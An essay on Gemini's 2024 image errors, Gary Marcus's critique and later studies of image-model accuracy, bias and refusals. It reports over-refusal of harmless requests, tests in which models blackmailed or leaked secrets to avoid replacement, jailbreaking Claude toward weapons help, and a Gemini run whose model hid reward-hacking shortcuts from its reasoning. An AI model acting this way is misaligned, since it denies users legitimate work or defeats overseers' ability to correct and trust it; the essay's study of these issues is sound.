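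Much of what Marcus says is compatible with haste, because a company in a hurry could easily release a system that lacks judgement. Willner and Mitchell disagree with him about whether more time would have helped. They thought careful developers could teach such a system to handle different kinds of request, while he thought the technology was not capable of this.

### What the models already knew

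The image errors may have occurred because the instruction to vary people's race and sex was wrong in itself, or because it was reasonable but lacked exceptions. Or, as Marcus believed, the model may have been unable to tell where the exceptions belonged.

Whether the instruction itself was wrong is partly a question of values. People who object to any adjustment by race will dislike it even for a picture of someone walking a dog, while to others Google's aim of serving a worldwide audience seems reasonable in that case. But the instruction alone does not explain the errors. OpenAI also told its systems to vary the people they drew, and after some awkward early results it had mostly avoided similar ones, according to Ars Technica.

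One informal test supports the view that the rewriting caused the errors. The reporter at Tom's Guide requested pictures of people from medieval England from ImageFX, another Google tool, which used Imagen 2 without Gemini in between. The pictures were historically accurate. Imagen 2 did not need to understand history to produce them, since most of the pictures of medieval England it had learned from presumably showed white people. But the test shows that Imagen 2 could draw such people correctly when nothing altered the request.

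It is harder to say whether the language model that rewrote the prompts could have recognised the exceptions. OpenAI's rule about unspecified race would not have been enough, because "a German soldier from 1943" does not mention race. Ars Technica suggested telling Gemini not to add diversity to historical subjects, which works only if the model can identify a historical subject and who took part.

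Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on this in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, which measures how much such instructions reduce accuracy. They could not test Gemini because of the pause, so they used Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 3. They built 756 test cases, 600 about race and 156 about sex, each naming a historical event and a group of people involved in it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, proposed the events and worked out the correct answers from Wikipedia. Two people checked a sample of 130 cases and found about 93% correct.

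The researchers asked for pictures of each group with and without a diversity instruction, such as "from diverse racial groups". Software then found the faces and assigned each to one of seven racial categories and one of two sexes. One measure of accuracy was the share of categories that a picture correctly included or left out. Averaged over two wordings of the instruction, DALL-E 3's accuracy fell by about 13% for race and 10% for sex. The excess of diversity over the historical record grew by more than half for race and roughly quadrupled for sex. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, by about 6% for race and very little for sex.

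Wan and colleagues then tried to correct the errors in DALL-E 3. In one version, a language model reasoned step by step about the request before DALL-E 3 made the picture. In the others, which they call fact-augmented intervention, a language model first described who had really taken part, using either its own knowledge or Wikipedia articles, and added this to the prompt. The table gives the share of categories that DALL-E 3 got right, averaged over the two wordings.

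| Prompt | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 78.4% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.5% | 70.7% |
| Instruction plus step-by-step reasoning | 63.9% | 70.9% |
| Instruction plus the language model's own knowledge | 63.5% | 79.2% |
| Instruction plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.0% | 78.4% |

The language model had evidently learned most of the relevant history. When it wrote that history down, accuracy on sex recovered completely and accuracy on race recovered most of the way. Wikipedia improved accuracy on race further, so the model's knowledge had gaps, but they were not the main cause of the drop in accuracy.

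Step-by-step reasoning alone undid nearly all the harm for race, though Wan and colleagues present it as a failure. It did fail for sex, where the model could correctly identify that only men had taken part in an event and then start planning how to change that.

The example of the men is the study's best support for Marcus, because the model had the fact but did not treat it as relevant. Yet the instruction was to show diversity, with no mention of history. A person following it literally would do the same, though a sensible person might first ask whether it was meant to apply. Marcus wanted that behaviour, and these models did not show it. But giving the image model the facts was a fairly simple fix that restored most of the accuracy without removing the diversity instruction.

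There are reasons to be cautious about the figures. Even with no instruction, DALL-E 3 got about a third of the racial categories wrong, though the software that classified the faces may have caused some of these errors. For one wording, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion have identical results on sex across all four of the study's measures. This looks like a copying error, although the other wording gives a similar result. The study also used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, three months after Gemini's errors, which was probably more capable than the small rewriting model that Solana describes. The study therefore shows that a good language model of 2024 could supply the missing facts, but not that Google's rewriting model could.

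The evidence best supports the explanation that the image errors came from a reasonable instruction that lacked the necessary exceptions. But Google's system went further, overriding even users who had explicitly asked for historical accuracy.

The refusals fit Marcus's wider complaint better. Nobody at Google seems to have decided that Gemini should refuse to draw white families, and Raghavan said the company had not wanted it to refuse any particular group. The refusals came from tuning that Google had meant for other purposes. This is a failure of steering, which means getting a model to do what its maker intends across all requests, including unforeseen ones. It is not clearly a failure of understanding, because Gemini had to recognise what each user was asking for in order to refuse to draw a white family and then offer pictures of Asians.

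## Whether image models became easier to steer after 2024

In February 2024, Marcus predicted that Google would soon patch some of the embarrassing examples, but that the underlying problem was unlikely to get much better "anytime soon". If Gemini stopped drawing female popes, that would fulfil only the first prediction, since the second concerns requests that nobody at Google has thought of yet. Reliability on such requests is hard to measure because developers can prepare for any case that appears in a published test.

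### People return to Gemini's pictures

On 28 August 2024, after a six-month pause, Google announced that Gemini would again generate pictures of people (Axios, *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people*, 2024). The feature used Imagen 3, the successor to the model behind the February pictures, and was at first available only to paying subscribers who wrote in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better test sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad results. Gemini would still not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of minors, or excessively violent or sexual scenes.

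The ban on identifiable people covers one of Marcus's cases, a photorealistic picture of the three Apollo 11 astronauts. On a plain reading of the rule, Gemini should have declined to draw them, which would have avoided the error without fixing its cause. Google later relaxed its approach. PetaPixel's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos* (2025) found that the image model Google released in November 2025 had few safeguards against recreating a real person's likeness.

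### A picture model that can look things up

By then Google had changed the design as well as the rules. In February 2024, one model rewrote the user's request and another drew the picture. In 2025 Google moved image generation into the Gemini models themselves, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, nicknamed Nano Banana. Nano Banana Pro followed on 20 November. Google built it on Gemini 3 Pro and promised in *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* that reasoning and knowledge of the world would make its pictures more accurate. The model can also take facts from Google Search, according to Google's *How to use Nano Banana Pro, like a Pro!* (2025). The references in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) list two successors, Nano Banana 2 and a cheaper Lite version that came out by June 2026.

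This design resembles the remedy Wan and colleagues tried in 2024, in which a language model wrote down who took part in an event before DALL-E 3 drew it. Their results suggest that Nano Banana Pro should make fewer historical mistakes than its predecessors, and it does on one demanding test.

*GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests image models on 1,000 drawing questions in the style of school and university exams, covering ten subjects. Each question comes with a correct picture and a list of yes-or-no marking points, and GPT-5 marks the drawings. Under the strict score, a drawing counts only if every point is right and the spelling, logic and legibility are nearly perfect.

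| Model | History, strict score | All subjects, strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 Ultra (Google) | 0% | 7.8% |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 97.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI) | 2.4% | 13.1% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 51.2% | 42.5% |

Strict marking exaggerates the improvement. With partial credit, Imagen 4 Ultra gets 57.8% in history and Nano Banana Pro gets 99.9%. The history set also seems small, as the percentages are consistent with 41 questions, one of which Nano Banana Pro failed. Even so, the improvement is very large. Marcus had named history as a subject in which AI's common sense was barely growing, and 21 months later that was out of date, at least for exam questions.

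GenExam is less informative about the kind of request that Gemini got wrong. Its prompts average 75 words and specify much of what the picture must contain, whereas a user who wants a picture of a pope may type one word. Wang and colleagues also did not design it to check the race or sex of the people shown. A high score means that Nano Banana Pro can put historical facts into a picture when a detailed question requires them, but it might still fail to treat a short request as historical.

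De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) tested short requests in *Synthetic History*. They asked three open models, none of them Google's, for "a person" doing one of 100 everyday things in one of ten periods, and collected 30,000 pictures. A language model proposed possible anachronisms, and three models then checked the pictures for them. Stable Diffusion 3 did worst, with anachronisms in 20% of its 19th-century pictures and 25% of those set in the 1930s. One picture set in the 18th century included headphones. In such cases the activity seems to have affected the picture more than the date did, so that "listening to music" produced modern equipment whatever the century.

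These figures are rough, because the automatic check agreed with human judges only 75% of the time. The findings on race and sex are weaker still, because the study compared the images with GPT-4o's estimate of who would plausibly have been there. None of the three models has a reasoning step before it generates an image, so the results apply more to the technology Marcus was criticising in 2024 than to what Google now sells.

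Nano Banana Pro checks each picture against the request, and in rare cases it detects a mismatch and tries again. But according to *Banana100* (2026), its reviews usually report full confidence even when the picture fails the request completely. The test was unusual, since the model had to replicate images up to 100 times over. Still, a reliable self-check would help most with unforeseen requests, because nobody has prepared the model for them.

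Marcus's criticism shifted from images of popes to whether image models understand what they draw. In 2026 he published "ChatGPT doesn't know its whisk from its elbow", with the subtitle "Medical illustrators can rest easy". According to PulseAugur's summary, *Gary Marcus criticizes ChatGPT's image generation for lacking functional understanding*, he argues that a system can draw a thing without understanding how it works. Language Log's 2025 post *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* gives an example in which GPT-5 draws a reasonable possum and then mislabels its parts.

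*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise*, a benchmark of scientific illustration from June 2026, gives him some support. OpenAI's newer GPT Image 2 scored highest of nine models for following instructions, with 0.66 out of 1. It also scored highest for "reasoning enrichment", which goes beyond carrying out the instructions, but with only 0.33. Nano Banana Pro scored 0.63 and 0.28. The subtitle's reassurance to illustrators was fair in mid-2026, though it may not hold for long if scores rise as fast as they did on GenExam.

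### Who appears when the user does not say

Marcus also wanted a system that would show different people for chief executives of the 1950s and chief executives of today. Studies of occupations test half of this. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that most models exaggerated the real imbalance between men and women in a profession, and often drew men for neutral professions. Amazon's Nova Canvas came close to equal numbers, so the bias is not inevitable. But equal numbers would be wrong for a boardroom in 1955, and a model that produced them for every request would repeat Google's 2024 mistake in a milder form.

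*BAFIS* (2026) compared requests in English and German and found that the German ones produced less gender bias in most categories but more ethnic bias. A developer who tuned a model only on English requests would miss this difference.

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures with GPT Image 1.5 and Google's original Nano Banana, using four requests that specified nothing about the person, such as "a person, photorealistic". Software then estimated the race and sex of each face. It classified 95.9% of Nano Banana's people as white and 93.7% as women, and it classified nobody in the model's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian. This was the opposite of the error behind the row over Gemini two years earlier, when Google's model drew too few white people.

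Such software makes mistakes, and when Balestri measured skin tone separately, Nano Banana's pictures showed a wider range than GPT Image 1.5's. Balestri also used Google's interface for developers, and the Gemini app may behave differently. If the result does carry over to the app, improvement on the notorious cases would be weak evidence of better judgement. A model that makes nearly everyone white will draw German soldiers of 1943 with the right skin colour even if it has no information about them. Correct pictures of the founding fathers might only mean that Google had stopped asking for variety.

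GPT Image 1.5 had a different problem: it drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" but 27.5% of the time for "someone". OpenAI very probably didn't want this, and users would have no reason to expect it. This is better evidence for the second half of Marcus's forecast than another inaccurate image of a pope would be, because it shows that a current model's output can change drastically with a choice of words that hardly anyone would think to test.

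Researchers have at least begun to measure both kinds of error together. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) introduces a benchmark that penalises too much diversity as well as too little. Under its criteria, a pope should be male and a maharaja should be Indian. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) separates questions that need accuracy from questions that need diversity, and proves that its scores for the two trade off against each other. No fixed amount of diversity can therefore suit every request. The model has to identify which kind of request it has received, as Marcus said in 2024.

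### Refusals and their opposite

Gemini's other fault in 2024 was over-refusal, which was still common among image models a year later. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested several systems on a sample of 1,800 from its 4,600 harmless requests that look risky, such as a tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks in the game Minecraft. Imagen 3, the model with which Gemini resumed generating images of people, refused 29.1%. DALL-E 3 refused 18.5% through OpenAI's developer interface and 51.7% of a smaller sample through ChatGPT. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because Cheng and colleagues picked requests that were likely to cause them.

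Imagen 3 refused 48.6% of harmful requests, less than twice the rate at which it refused harmless requests that resembled them. On illegal activities, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused more of the harmless requests (74%) than the harmful ones (67%). In one pair, a request for a video-game scene about planning heroin-smuggling routes was refused, while a request for a picture of real smugglers at work was not. Systems that blocked more harmful requests also tended to block more harmless ones. The filters appear to have reacted largely to alarming words.

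Cheng and colleagues also tried prompt rewriting, the technique behind the historical errors of 2024. They had a Gemini model rephrase harmless requests to sound less alarming. Imagen 3's refusal rate for requests about illegal activities fell from 48% to 2%, but only 44% of the rewritten requests kept their original meaning. The hidden rewriting in 2024 had also changed what users asked for.

By November 2025, the complaint about Google was that its model refused too few requests. For The Verge's *Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel*, reporters asked Nano Banana Pro for "an airplane flying into the twin towers" and a rifleman in the bushes of Dealey Plaza, where John F. Kennedy was shot. The model drew both in several styles and added the dates of the events, though the reporters had not mentioned 9/11 or Kennedy.

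Marcus had attributed bad guardrails to models' lack of understanding. Here the model recognised the history, but the guardrail still did not block the pictures. Perhaps Google meant to allow them, since under its guidelines Gemini should be "maximally helpful" while avoiding real-world harm. Either way, a better grasp of history did not automatically bring the caution critics wanted.

### From guardrails to control

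By mid-2025, Marcus had widened his argument beyond images. *LLMs* (Marcus, 2025), published on 22 June, asked whether anyone would ever be able to control language models at all. ChatGPT had falsely claimed to have read a writer's work, and users could get Anthropic's Claude to help with biological weapons despite its instructions not to. In Anthropic's tests, models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Marcus concluded that Claude "doesn't really understand its instructions, and it can't keep to them", and that this was not improving.

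At a conference that December, Marcus said of language models that "you can't really align them", according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). Digital Watch's *LLM shortcomings highlighted by Gary Marcus during industry debate* reports his reason, that the models lack robust internal models of the world and reliable constraints. In another newsletter post, Marcus argues that developers will never manage to patch "an endless list of vulnerabilities". This extends the 2024 forecast from a model's images to all of its behaviour.

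The failures Marcus collects are good evidence that developers cannot fully control their models, but weaker evidence that the models' poor understanding is the reason. ChatGPT's inventions fit that explanation well, though he admits that newer reasoning models would probably have done "markedly better" in that conversation. A user who tricks Claude into discussing weapons is attacking it on purpose, which nobody did when asking Gemini for a Viking. Blackmail fits the explanation worst, because a model has to work out what someone fears in order to blackmail them. Marcus also acknowledges that Anthropic had not seen the blackmail outside its tests.

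The same post briefly mentions Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. After Musk had publicly called the model shameful, Marcus wrote that "even Elon can't" control it. A much better example came about two weeks later, when xAI changed Grok's instructions, telling it among other things not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X. This closely resembles the Gemini case, although the politics are reversed. Each company tried to correct what it saw as a bias and got a result far beyond what it had asked for.

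Google reported a subtler case in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model wrote about shortcuts much less but did not take fewer of them, and a growing share went unmentioned. The accompanying safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that the run was small and not part of any released model. In a similar run without the misplaced penalty, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause.

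Google found this error itself and cites it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so developers do learn from such accidents. But anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the training had worked. Tests of image models can be similarly misleading when they consist of last year's famous mistakes.
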